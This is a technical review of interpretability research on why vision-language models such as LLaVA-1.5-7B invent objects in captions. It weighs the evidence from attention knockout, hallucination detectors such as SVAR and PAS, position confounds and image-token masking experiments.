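| InternVL2-76B, captions | 20 to 40 of 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | mostly 4 to 20 of 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, yes/no questions on objects in the picture | around 14 and 15 of 32, at the last position |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, counting with a short answer | for the question, up to about 44 of 64 in synthetic scenes and about 24 in photographs; for the answer, none |

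In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer takes place before layers 20 to 27, where object words attend most to the image. So attention may peak after much of the necessary transfer is done.

The pattern does not hold for every model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to the image tokens of one object, four layers at a time. The blocking impaired its LLaVA models most in the early to middle layers and hardly at all in later ones, but it impaired InternVL most in the middle to later layers. Weak attention to the image in late layers could therefore matter more in models like InternVL than in LLaVA.

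### A model may use what it does not need

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that a model may normally read the image directly in its late layers but fall back on the text positions when that route is blocked. A knockout would then make the direct route look unused even though the model normally uses it.

In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B answered the same question about two images, such as "What is the person holding?" for a photograph of a person with a banana and another of a person with a phone. The hidden states of the question words were then copied from the phone run into the banana run. If the answer changes to "phone", the model reads it from the question words, and if it stays "banana", the model reads it from the image tokens.

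When the model named objects in photographs, its answer followed the image tokens in 96.7% of cases, even after the researchers replaced the question words' states in every layer. Yet accuracy rose by 1.4 points when they blocked the last position from attending to the image in all layers. When they replaced the photograph with noise and inserted the question words' states from the normal run, the model still answered 81.9% of the questions correctly. For questions about spatial relations, image information normally reached the answer through the question words, and blocking those words from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points.

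This result contradicts the strong version of completed transfer, in which the late layers do not use the image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the final position normally reads an object's identity from the image tokens at later layers. The result supports a weaker version, in which the text positions hold enough information for a correct answer without this step. Salazar and colleagues also suggest that the direct route from the image tokens to the final position can act as a noisy competing signal, because blocking it sometimes improved accuracy slightly.

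Direct access mattered much more for the captions Kaduri and colleagues studied, where removing it completely halved F1. The likely reason is that a question about what a person is holding specifies the relevant object, whereas the prompt "describe the image" does not specify which details the caption will need.

### Invented objects in knockout studies

None of these knockout and tracing studies gives separate layer-by-layer results for correct and invented objects. Li, Ye and colleagues traced only objects that were in the picture, and Salazar and colleagues kept only image pairs that the model had answered correctly. Kaduri and colleagues used free captions, but they compared them with the model's own earlier caption, not with the photograph.

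That scoring can hide a change in hallucination. Suppose a normal caption names ten objects, one of them an invented microwave. If a late block removes only the microwave, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. If the block replaces the microwave with an invented toaster, F1 is 0.9. Both captions score above the 0.8 that Kaduri and colleagues treated as no change, but only the first has no invented objects.

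The closest experiment removes image tokens rather than blocking layers. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) set to zero the eight image tokens that received the most attention from an object word. About 80% of the invented objects disappeared from the captions, compared with about 10% of the real ones. Many invented objects therefore depended on particular image tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the model having stopped using the image. The experiment does not show which layers the dependence arose in.

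Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, measure the effect of each attention head on the word the model is about to write. They split the head's output into the part from image tokens and the part from text tokens:

$$o = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j v_j$$

They then estimate how the word's log-probability would change if either part were missing. Unlike knockout, this does not shift the image's attention weight to the text. In some heads, the image part makes the word less likely while the text part makes it more likely, a pattern they call a hallmark of hallucination. They argue that text can determine the word even when the image receives plenty of attention. But the prompt words also carry image content, so a strong text part may reflect both the language prior and information,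 correct or not, that an earlier layer took from the image.

### From the knockout results to the cause of hallucination

LLaVA-1.5-7B's last layers attend little to the image even when the model names an object correctly, so low attention there cannot by itself explain why it invents one. The knockout results support this: in the models and tasks above, correct naming mostly survives when researchers remove late attention to the image altogether. The difference between "microwave" and "refrigerator" could then come from the encoder, the language prior, or an error in transferring image information in the middle layers.

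Wang and colleagues add that, in layers 20 to 27, real and invented objects receive similar amounts of attention.

Knockout cannot rule out a weaker form of the neglect explanation, because it shows what happens when attention falls to zero but not what would happen if attention rose. Perhaps the middle layers occasionally transfer the wrong object, and more attention to the image in the late layers would correct it. Weak late attention would then leave the error uncorrected but not cause it. Li, Ye and colleagues raise another possibility, that detail from the middle layers degrades as it passes through the later ones. In that case the transfer succeeded, but the model lost the information afterwards.

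### Small details, long captions and second looks

Defenders of the neglect reading can reply that prominent objects survive when attention to the image is blocked in late layers, but small ones do not. The captions of InternVL2-76B give this some support, since they lost a bagel, a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste when the generated words had no direct access to the image in any layer. Kaduri and colleagues checked where the model had found such details, using 231 of them from 68 images. They counted a detail as localised if its word's attention peaked within 40 pixels of the object. Accuracy reached almost 73%, in the middle layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, localisation was good in layers 16 to 24 of 32, somewhat later than the layers where most of the transfer happens. The reply is therefore stronger for LLaVA's layers 20 to 24 than for its last five.

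In a further test, Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process "describe the image" and then answer yes/no questions from MME, a general benchmark for vision-language models, using only the information stored in the prompt words. When asked whether an object was in the picture, it was right 56.7% of the time, close to chance, compared with 98.3% with the full image. Adding the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer raised accuracy to 91.7%. The stored description is therefore too rough to show reliably whether a particular object is present, unless the question about that object comes before the transfer.

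The evidence is less clear for long captions. In the eight models that Yang and colleagues studied, attention to the image dropped most over a caption in the middle-to-deep layers, and invented objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones. *HaloProbe* (2026), which looked only at the first mention of each object, found instead that attention decayed quickly over the caption in the first ten layers but stayed fairly stable in the last ten. Blocking attention to the image in late layers might still harm the tenth sentence more than the first. Kaduri and colleagues scored whole captions, so their results cannot show whether it does.

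The best evidence that a model needs to attend to the image again while answering comes from the counting experiments. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only the final number, it didn't need access to the image during the answer, provided that the question tokens had already had access. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, blocking the image during the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on a set of 50 synthetic scenes, depending on how Osaka and colleagues ran the model. Blocking it only from layer 40 of 64 onwards lowered accuracy about as much as blocking it in every layer, so the deep layers did need the image in this case.

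The deep layers no longer needed the image once the answer contained the right details. In follow-up questions about the objects in one quadrant of a scene, blocking these layers' access to the image reduced accuracy if the block began before the model had named the relevant colours, but had no visible effect if it began afterwards. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored image content midway through the answer with that of a recoloured scene. The model's count shifted towards the new scene only if it had not yet named the colours.

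Each new object in a caption is a detail that the preceding text has not yet stated, so a whole caption may resemble the early stage of these answers, and late layers might need the image again for every object. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B was counting coloured shapes rather than writing captions, and InternVL2-76B wrote nearly unchanged captions without attending to the image after layer 40 of 80. A test on captions would have to block the late layers' attention to the image just before each new object and score the result against the photograph.

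## Whether invented objects receive less attention than real ones

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B disagree about whether invented objects receive less attention than real ones. Jiang and colleagues found that the model attends less to the image when naming an invented object than when naming a real one, while Wang and colleagues found no difference. They disagree partly because they measured different layers. Both comparisons also mix words from different points in the caption. Invented objects tend to come late, when the model attends less to the image regardless of what it writes. When researchers compare first mentions at the same point in the caption, most of the gap disappears.

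### Lower attention in layers 6 to 19

Jiang and colleagues noticed the pattern in a single caption. When the model wrote "bus" and "car", which were in the picture, it attended strongly to the image in the middle layers. When it wrote "people" and "fire hydrant", which were not, attention in those layers was visibly weaker. To test this on a larger scale, they compared the 4,397 real object words in their captions with 1,842 invented ones. For each word $y$ they computed the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR):

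$$\text{SVAR}(y) = \sum_{\ell=6}^{19} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$ is the visual attention share of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ when the model generates $y$, and $H$ is the number of heads. SVAR averages this share over the heads in each layer and sums the averages over the 14 layers, so it can range from 0 to 14.

Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to help choose these layers. In layers 6 to 19, the heads attend to the image, but the image tokens do not decode to words that match the picture. The researchers take this to mean that the model is still adding visual information to the word being generated. In layers 20 to 27, the image tokens do decode to matching words.

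The table shows SVAR divided by the number of layers, which is the average visual attention share per layer. For the two other models, Jiang and colleagues chose the layers that serve the same function.

| Model | Layers | Real objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–19 of 32 | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6–19 of 40 | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Shikra-7B | 4–14 of 32 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
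| MiniGPT-4-7B | 4–15 of 32 | 18.8% | 13.9% |

Real objects receive more attention than invented ones in all four models, and with thousands of words per model, chance is not a plausible explanation. The two groups still overlap a great deal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average is 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for invented ones, a difference slightly smaller than the standard deviation within each group, which the test statistic implies is about 0.50.

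Jiang and colleagues then used SVAR as a detector, treating words with a low score as invented. Its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 74%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 50%. The average precision was 88%, but guessing would give about 70%, because they counted real objects as the class to find and 70% of the words were real. SVAR's AUROC was about nine points higher than that of internal confidence, a detector that uses the logit lens to look for the object's name anywhere among the image tokens.

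They also trained a small neural network on the attention shares of individual heads. With layers 6 to 19, it reached an AUROC of 90.2% and classified 84.5% of the words correctly. Both scores are much better than SVAR's, but they come from a trained classifier with hundreds of inputs.

The choice of layers made little difference to this network. Its AUROC was 89.6% with only the first five layers and 84.3% with only the last five. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the other layers also contain information about hallucination, though less explicitly. The score for the first five layers is hard to explain if the network is detecting how closely the model attends to the image, because the model has barely begun to process the image there. A simpler possibility is that attention in the early layers reveals how far into the caption the word comes.

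Jiang and colleagues also report that attention is less consistent for invented objects. For the real object "bus", each head attended to a different detail of the bus, whereas for the invented object "people", the heads attended to several unrelated objects. The researchers suspect that the word then receives a mixture of features from different objects, which later layers wrongly process as something else. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, so it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in SVAR.

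### Equal attention in layers 20 to 27

Wang and colleagues used CHAIR to separate real from invented objects in their 500 captions and averaged the visual attention share over layers 20 to 27. They found no systematic difference between the two groups. They report the same in their supplement for LLaVA-1.5-13B (layers 22 to 29), Shikra-7B (19 to 29) and Qwen2-VL-7B (15 to 28). In all four models, words that do not name objects attended much less to the image than words for real or invented objects did.

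In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR covers layers 6 to 19, while Wang and colleagues chose layers 20 to 27. The two results can both be correct, because invented objects may receive less attention than real ones in the earlier layers and the same amount in the later ones. Wang and colleagues had a quarter as many images, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since a gap as large as the one in SVAR would still have been obvious.

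The supplement goes further and describes the attention curves of real and invented objects as highly similar across all layers. This is harder to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' results, but the conflict may be mostly due to the chart's scale. The difference they found for LLaVA-1.5-7B is about three percentage points per layer, which is hard to see on a 0–100% axis. The prompts also differ. Jiang and colleagues asked for a description "in detail", which probably gives longer captions than "Describe this image", and so more objects from late in the caption.

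Wang and colleagues argue that the model errs in what it attends to. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention from each object word. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a suitcase in the image, the attended tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground, and the tokens there did not decode to anything like "cell phone".

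They turned this into a detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check:

1. Select the words whose visual attention share in layers 20 to 27 is above 15%, and keep only the nouns, because adjectives and numbers can also attend to the image fairly strongly.
2. Find the three image tokens that receive the most attention from each word.
3. Decode those tokens with the logit lens.
4. Classify the object as real if a decoded word is close enough to it in meaning, and as invented otherwise.

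They compared it with three earlier detectors on captions of 500 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Detector | What it uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | probability of the word | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal confidence | whether the object's name appears among the decoded image tokens | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SVAR | total attention to the image, layers 6 to 19 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
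| Logit-Lens Consistency Check | what the attended regions decode to, layers 20 to 27 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

SVAR did clearly worse than the check, but it still found 72% of the invented objects, and 65% of the words it flagged were invented. Flagging words at random would give a precision equal to the share of invented objects in the sample, which is usually well below half (30% for Jiang and colleagues). So the amount of attention in layers 6 to 19 helps to separate real objects from invented ones, even though the amount in layers 20 to 27 doesn't.

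The table is less useful for deciding whether the amount of attention matters more than its content. SVAR and the check use different layers as well as different quantities, and Wang and colleagues designed the winning detector. The check would also catch errors whatever their cause. If there is no cell phone in the picture, correctly decoding a region cannot produce "cell phone", whether the word came from the blurry patch or from the preceding text. Wang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by masking the attended regions, but that experiment is more about where the words come from than about the amount of attention.

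### Attention at the same point in the caption

Many real objects appear in the opening sentences, while invented objects come mostly from the end, where attention to the image is lower anyway. A simple average therefore doesn't separate the effect of position from any effect of being invented. Jiang and colleagues plotted where each kind appears, but did not control for position when comparing the SVAR of the two kinds of object.

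*HaloProbe* compared attention to invented and real objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using captions of 5,000 COCO images and the same layers as SVAR. At most positions in the caption, invented objects received as much attention as real ones, or more. Averaged over all positions, however, real objects received more, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The reversal follows from how an average works. Let $A$ be a word's attention to the image, $t$ its position in the caption and $y$ its label, real or invented. The average for each label is

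$$E[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, E[A \mid y, t]$$

where $p(t \mid y)$ is the share of objects with label $y$ that appear at position $t$. Real and invented objects have different values of $p(t \mid y)$, so the average can favour real objects even if invented ones receive more attention at every position.

Here is an invented example with only two positions, early and late:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Share that come early | Average |
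|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Average attention to real objects is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and to invented objects it is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16, where the weights are the shares of objects that come early and late. Real objects seem to receive far more attention, although they receive less than invented ones both early and late. If half the objects of each kind came early, the averages would be 0.20 for real objects and 0.22 for invented ones.

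With these numbers, a detector that flags every object whose attention is below 0.20 would still catch 80% of the invented objects and wrongly flag 20% of the real ones. Flagging every object mentioned late in the caption, without measuring attention, would give the same result. A good detection score for SVAR therefore does not show that invented objects receive less attention than real ones at the same point in a caption.

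Repeated mentions distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A model often returns to a real object, as in "a refrigerator stands by the wall" and later "the refrigerator is white", but it usually mentions an invented object only once. The model attends more strongly to the image at first mentions than at later ones, and first mentions make up a larger share of the mentions of invented objects, which raises their average attention at any given position. When *HaloProbe* compared only first mentions at the same position, real and invented objects received about the same amount of attention. Equal attention is therefore a better summary of its result for these layers than greater attention to invented objects.

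The same study also examined attention when an object was first mentioned. In the first ten layers, attention differed little between real and invented objects. In the last ten, invented objects sometimes received more attention than real ones. If hallucination came from the late layers attending too little to the image, one would expect invented objects to receive less.

*HaloProbe* averaged the attention to the 20 image tokens that received the most, out of 576, rather than measuring the total visual attention share in layers 6 to 19 (SVAR). This weakens the evidence, because an invented object could receive a lot of attention on a few image tokens, perhaps sinks, and still have a lower total. Repeating the comparison with SVAR, at matched positions and for first mentions only, would settle this.

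### How much of the signal is position

*HaloProbe* also trained a detector on position, repetition, the model's confidence in the word, and attention from every head in every layer. Its AUROC was 93.5% with all of this information and 81.7% with only the position, the number of mentions and whether the mention was the first. Those three features come from the text alone, and they do at least as well as SVAR, for which Jiang and colleagues reported 74%. The 81.7% and 74% come from different samples, so the exact difference means little.

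Attention was still informative, since removing it lowered the full detector's AUROC from 93.5% to 82.8%. On a test set balanced so that position no longer indicated whether an object was real, the part of the detector that uses internal signals reached 87.7%. Real and invented objects therefore differ somewhat even at equal positions, but the difference lies in the pattern across individual heads and layers.

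This pattern is weak evidence about cause, though. For each head, the detector uses the average of the 20 highest attention weights on the image and how evenly they are spread, both when the model writes the object's name and at the following step. Attention at the following step can help detect an invented object, but it cannot have caused the invention because the model has already written the name.

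A harder test shows how much detectors can rely on position. It included only unusual cases, with invented objects at positions 10 to 30 and real objects at positions 110 to 130. A version of the detector trained in the ordinary way, which could use position as a shortcut, classified 52.7% of them correctly, close to guessing. The version trained on balanced data did better, at 62.3%, but still lost most of its advantage.

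### Attention to the caption so far

If an invented object comes from the preceding text, the model might give more attention to its own caption when it writes the object's name. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, built a detector on this idea. Their Prelim Attention Score is the share of attention that an object word gives to the previously generated tokens:

$$\text{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} a^{(h)}_{k,j}$$

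Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, including the image tokens, and $a^{(h)}_{k,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when the model generates the token at position $k$. They use only the first layer, which worked best in their tests. An object with a high score is more likely to be invented.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the method with LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra on 5,000 COCO images and 5,823 images from Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs. Its average AUROC was 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for SVAR. On COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 84.2% and SVAR scored 81.5%. SVAR scored higher on COCO images with MiniGPT-4, at 88.0% against 85.6%. SVAR's lowest score was 71.9%, with Shikra. Jiang and colleagues had expected SVAR to have trouble with Shikra because that model gives the image a very high share of attention in nearly all layers.

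SVAR's score of 81.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B is well above the 74% that Jiang and colleagues reported using the same model, dataset and prompt but a different sample of images. A three-point difference between two detectors is therefore small compared with the difference between these two measurements of SVAR.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model has entered an alternative mode, relying on its own earlier words because it cannot get enough from the image. But the score also rises with position simply because later tokens have more generated tokens before them. Suppose the prompt has 640 tokens and attention is spread evenly over the whole input. When the model writes the 10th token of its caption, the nine earlier ones receive 9/649, or 1.4%, of the attention. When it writes the 100th, the 99 earlier ones receive 99/739, or 13.4%. A detector would rate the later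 word as more suspicious even though the model attends equally to every token.

Their comparison of the four sources of attention in the first layer fits this reading. The table gives the AUROC on COCO for detectors that each use a single source. For the image, the instruction and the start-of-text token, the detectors treat a low share of attention as a sign of hallucination.

| Attention in layer 1 to | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
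|---|---|---|---|
| Previously generated tokens | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| Instruction | 83.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Image | 84.1% | 85.3% | 77.0% |
| Start-of-text token | 83.1% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

Attention to the start-of-text token detects invented objects about as well as attention to the image does, even though that token is the same in every caption and contains nothing about the picture. Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so as the caption grows, its new tokens take attention from all three of the other sources, which would produce nearly identical scores. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also attribute the similarity to softmax, but argue that attention to the caption is the more direct signal. In the first layer, the advantage of attention to the caption over attention to the image comes almost entirely from one model, Shikra.

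They also tested this without using attention weights. They compared each object word's logit with its average logit when other photographs replaced the image and the caption so far stayed the same. If the image contributes little, replacing it should hardly change the logit. Using the size of that change to detect invented objects gave an AUROC of 76.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 88.1% on MiniGPT-4, so the words for invented objects do depend less on the particular image.

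Weak dependence on the image can result from an object's absence and need not indicate that the model neglected the image. In a model that sees well, a photograph with a refrigerator should raise the logit of "refrigerator" above its average over other photographs, but a photograph without a microwave should not do the same for "microwave".

### When the model names obscure objects first

An object's position in an ordinary caption helps predict whether it is invented, partly because models tend to mention obvious objects first. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a different order by prompting models to begin with the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see objects, which could be useful in a description for someone who cannot see the picture.

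Position alone then detected invented objects no better than methods that use only the model's output. SVAR and PAS also fell behind detectors that examine the hidden states, such as internal confidence. This supports the view that much of both scores' success comes from the usual order of a caption. The scores may still contain other information, since the result shows only a drop relative to other detectors.

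### Recent defences of an attention-based explanation

Some researchers still trace hallucination to how a model attends to the image. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) attributes it to distracted attention, which blurs the visual information, and proposes a correction.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) argues for a related view, that the problem is attention out of proportion to the information a token contributes. It measures this as the ratio of the two, so a value near 1 is proportionate, and a much higher or lower value means too much or too little attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, such imbalances occurred together with invented objects. The heads most associated with hallucination also had attention patterns closer to those of the language model before its training on images. These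 findings are compatible with real and invented objects receiving equal total attention, because a model can give the image enough attention overall but direct it to the wrong tokens.

A stronger reply to *HaloProbe* is that researchers should not hold position constant. As a caption gets longer, the model may attend less to the image, and this may cause it to invent objects. If so, comparing words at the same position would remove much of the effect that the comparison is meant to find.

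But attention still varies among words at the same position. If low attention caused models to invent objects, the words with less attention at a given position should be invented more often, and *HaloProbe* found no such tendency. The reply could still work if attention matters only through something that all late words share, such as a general loss of detail. But late words also share other things, including the lack of obvious objects left to mention, so comparing existing captions can't show that falling attention is responsible. Showing that would require changing the attention while keeping the position fixed.

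### The version of the claim that survives

In ordinary detailed captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B and three similar models attend less to the image on average when naming invented objects than when naming real ones. This difference appears in layers 6 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and in the corresponding layers of the other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image receives about 9% of attention per layer for invented objects and 12% for real ones. The difference is useful for detecting invented objects, but most of it probably reflects where in the caption the objects appear.

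In layers 20 to 27, invented objects and real objects mentioned for the first time receive similar amounts of attention, even without correction for position. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that an invented object receives less attention than a real one first mentioned at the same point. If a caption mentions "microwave" and "refrigerator" side by side and only one is wrong, the total amount of attention to the image is unlikely to explain the error. The attended regions and the pattern across heads differ more reliably between real and invented objects, but neither difference shows whether the error began in the image or in the text.

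## Whether invented objects come from language habits or from the image

The third claim is that the language prior supplies invented objects when the model attends too little to the image. In support of this, some invented objects return when researchers remove the image and keep only the text. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about two thirds of invented objects disappear when researchers mask the patches that the model attended to most. Those objects depend on something in the image, which the model may have attended to but misinterpreted.

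### The text-inertia test

Liu and colleagues had LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra describe COCO photographs and used CHAIR to find the invented objects. They then tested whether each one would come back without the image:

1. Cut the caption off just before the invented object.
2. Give the model the instruction and the shortened caption, but not the image, and let it continue writing.
3. Keep the first ten tokens of the continuation.
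4. Ask GPT-4 whether those tokens include the object, counting synonyms and similar expressions, with "Yes" or "No" as the only answers.

Liu and colleagues count an invented object as text inertia if it comes back. They used 500 samples and plotted the share of invented objects that came back for each model, which they call "a substantial proportion".

The ten-token window makes a match easier because the object doesn't have to be the model's next word. If the shortened caption is "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink. A", the continuation "window above the sink and a microwave" would count as a match for "microwave". The rule also doesn't exclude second mentions, so if the caption has already named the microwave, the model can produce a match by repeating it.

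A match shows that the preceding text is enough to produce the object, but a misread image patch may also have favoured "microwave" in the original caption. The text also depends on the image, because the model took the kitchen, the refrigerator and the oven from the photograph.

### The missing rate for real objects

Liu and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because they don't report how often objects that really are in the picture still appear in the caption without the image. Suppose 40 of 100 invented objects still appear. If only 10 of 100 real objects do, the preceding text favours invented objects in particular. If 40 real objects do too, the test only measures how predictable captions are. A fair comparison would also match real and invented objects by position in the caption and by how common they are, because invented objects tend to come late and are often everyday things.

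The rate for real objects could well be high. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the mirage effect, in which vision-language models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image they were not shown.

Two later studies come close to the missing comparison, though neither repeats the ten-token test on real objects. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. They then checked how the probability of each generated token $y_t$ changed when heavy noise covered the image:

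$$d(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v^*)}{\max\left[p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v),\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v^*)\right]}$$

Here $v$ is the clear image, $v^*$ the noisy one and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. If the noise lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.15, $d$ is 0.75 and the token depends strongly on the image. If the probability falls only to 0.55, $d$ is 0.08. Shen and colleagues call tokens with values between −0.25 and 0.25 image-invariant.

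Most generated tokens were image-invariant, meaning they depended little on the image, and these included most of the real objects as well as most of the invented ones. An invented object that reappears without the image is therefore weaker evidence of a language habit than it seems, since many correctly named objects would probably reappear too. These results need some caution because the noisy image still contains faint traces of the original, and because long names inflate the count of image-invariant tokens. In "Nintendo Wii", the opening "N" depends on the image, but the tokens that complete the name follow almost automatically.

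Shen and colleagues still attribute most inventions in image-invariant tokens to the language side, partly because about 95% of all inventions lie within three tokens of an image-invariant one. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. If half of all tokens were image-invariant and randomly placed in the caption, about 98% of tokens would have one within three places on either side.

*Revisit What You See* (2025) compared real and invented objects more directly. It removed the image tokens, fed the model its own earlier captions word by word, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely real object and the most likely invented object at each step. In captions that contained an invention, the leading real object was on average 21% more probable than the leading invented one when the model had the image. Without the image, the invented object was 10% more probable. The text alone therefore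 favoured invented objects, and the image usually reversed this. At the 190 steps where the model actually named an invented object, that object led by only about 14% with the image present. This is better evidence for a language prior than text inertia is, although it gives average probabilities rather than the rate at which each object returns.

### What the encoder detects and what the text predicts

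In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether hallucinations come from the vision encoder or the language model. They took the COCO questions from POPE's random split on which they counted LLaVA-1.5 as hallucinating, and tested its vision encoder, CLIP, on them alone by scoring how well each photograph matched the sentence "A photo of a [object]". CLIP answered 83.0% of these questions correctly. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model's prior causes most of the errors.

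Their other scores weaken this conclusion. CLIP's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If "yes" is the positive class, as usual in POPE, the three scores together imply the following counts for every 100 questions:

| Correct answer | Error by LLaVA-1.5 | Questions | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is in the photograph | missed a real object | 82 | 80 |
| The object is not in the photograph | affirmed an invented object | 18 | 3 |

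In most of these questions, LLaVA-1.5 had missed a real object, so a method that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%, almost as much as CLIP. When LLaVA-1.5 affirmed an object that wasn't there, CLIP made the same mistake about 85% of the time. A stricter match threshold would reject more absent objects but also miss more real ones. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of invented objects, and it may even be evidence that the encoder contributes to them.

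Ren and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with the image, $p_m$, and from the text alone, $p_u$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y) \ln \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

The difference between a model's predictions with and without the image can be measured as a number that is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ. It averaged 1.20 on questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly and 0.46 on those it got wrong, so the wrong answers were, on average, closer to what the model would predict without the image. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B counts seven dwarfs in a picture of Snow White that shows six, and it also answers "seven" without the picture.

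A small divergence shows that the image changed the prediction little, but it doesn't show why. Suppose a model asked whether there is a chair gives "yes" a probability of 40% without an image. An image with a chair in plain view raises this to 93%, while an image with a chair half hidden behind a table raises it only to 45%, so the model wrongly answers "no". The divergence is about 0.6 for the visible chair and 0.005 for the hidden one. The language model may have made little use of good information about the hidden chair, or the encoder may have supplied too little.

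POPE is also a coarse test of vision. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3%. The remaining 144 tokens were apparently enough for most questions. Results on POPE may not carry over to detailed captions, which name smaller objects.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image in 5,000 of its captions. The predictions differed most for words that describe the picture, such as nouns and adjectives, and were nearly identical for words such as "is". For nouns, the difference shrank as the caption grew, while the share of invented objects rose. Min and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the language prior. But a longer caption also contains more information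 from the picture, so the text alone would predict the next noun better even in an accurate caption.

They then tested how the text influences the model by shortening it. After each sentence, the model summarised its caption so far, and it used the summary in place of the full text when predicting nouns, adjectives and similar words. On 200 COCO images, CHAIR-S fell from 51.5% to 43.0%, with object recall unchanged at 79.1%. The earlier text therefore seems to contribute to invented objects. But a shorter text also leaves a larger share of attention for the image, so this experiment can't separate the effect of language habits from the effect of text drawing attention away from the image. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, also argue that context matters more than length itself.

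### Inventions that disappear with part of the image

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for invented objects that originate in the image. Their zeroing experiment, described earlier, used a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, in which the model also reported apples and oranges. For each token of the invented words, they found the five image tokens it attended to most, 14 in all, and replaced them with zeros. The new caption left out the apples and oranges and now mentioned the kiwis.

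Three of the 14 tokens were enough, all from an area that showed papayas. The logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange". The model had apparently mistaken the papayas for other fruit and then named that fruit.

To test this more widely, they collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA-1.5-7B consistently invented objects. Zeroing the five most attended image tokens for each invented object removed 74% of these objects, and the share of captions with at least one fell from 100% to 32%. In a separate test on 500 COCO images, an automatic version of their method lowered CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 38.8% while changing an average of about nine of the 576 image tokens. The comparison does not include object recall.

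Che and colleagues got nearly the same CHAIR-S whether they erased the patches from the photograph (39.0%) or from the encoder's output (40.4%). They infer that the bias comes from the image itself and has little to do with the encoder. The similar scores don't establish this, because erasing part of the photograph can also remove the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder mistakes a bread bin for a microwave, covering the bread bin in the photograph also removes the microwave from the caption.

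About 10% of real objects disappeared, compared with 80% of invented ones, but this contrast is also less clear than it looks. A refrigerator may cover a hundred patches, so the model can still recognise it without eight of them. The few real objects that disappeared were mostly small or near the edge of the picture, which suggests that the method partly detects how much visual evidence an object has.

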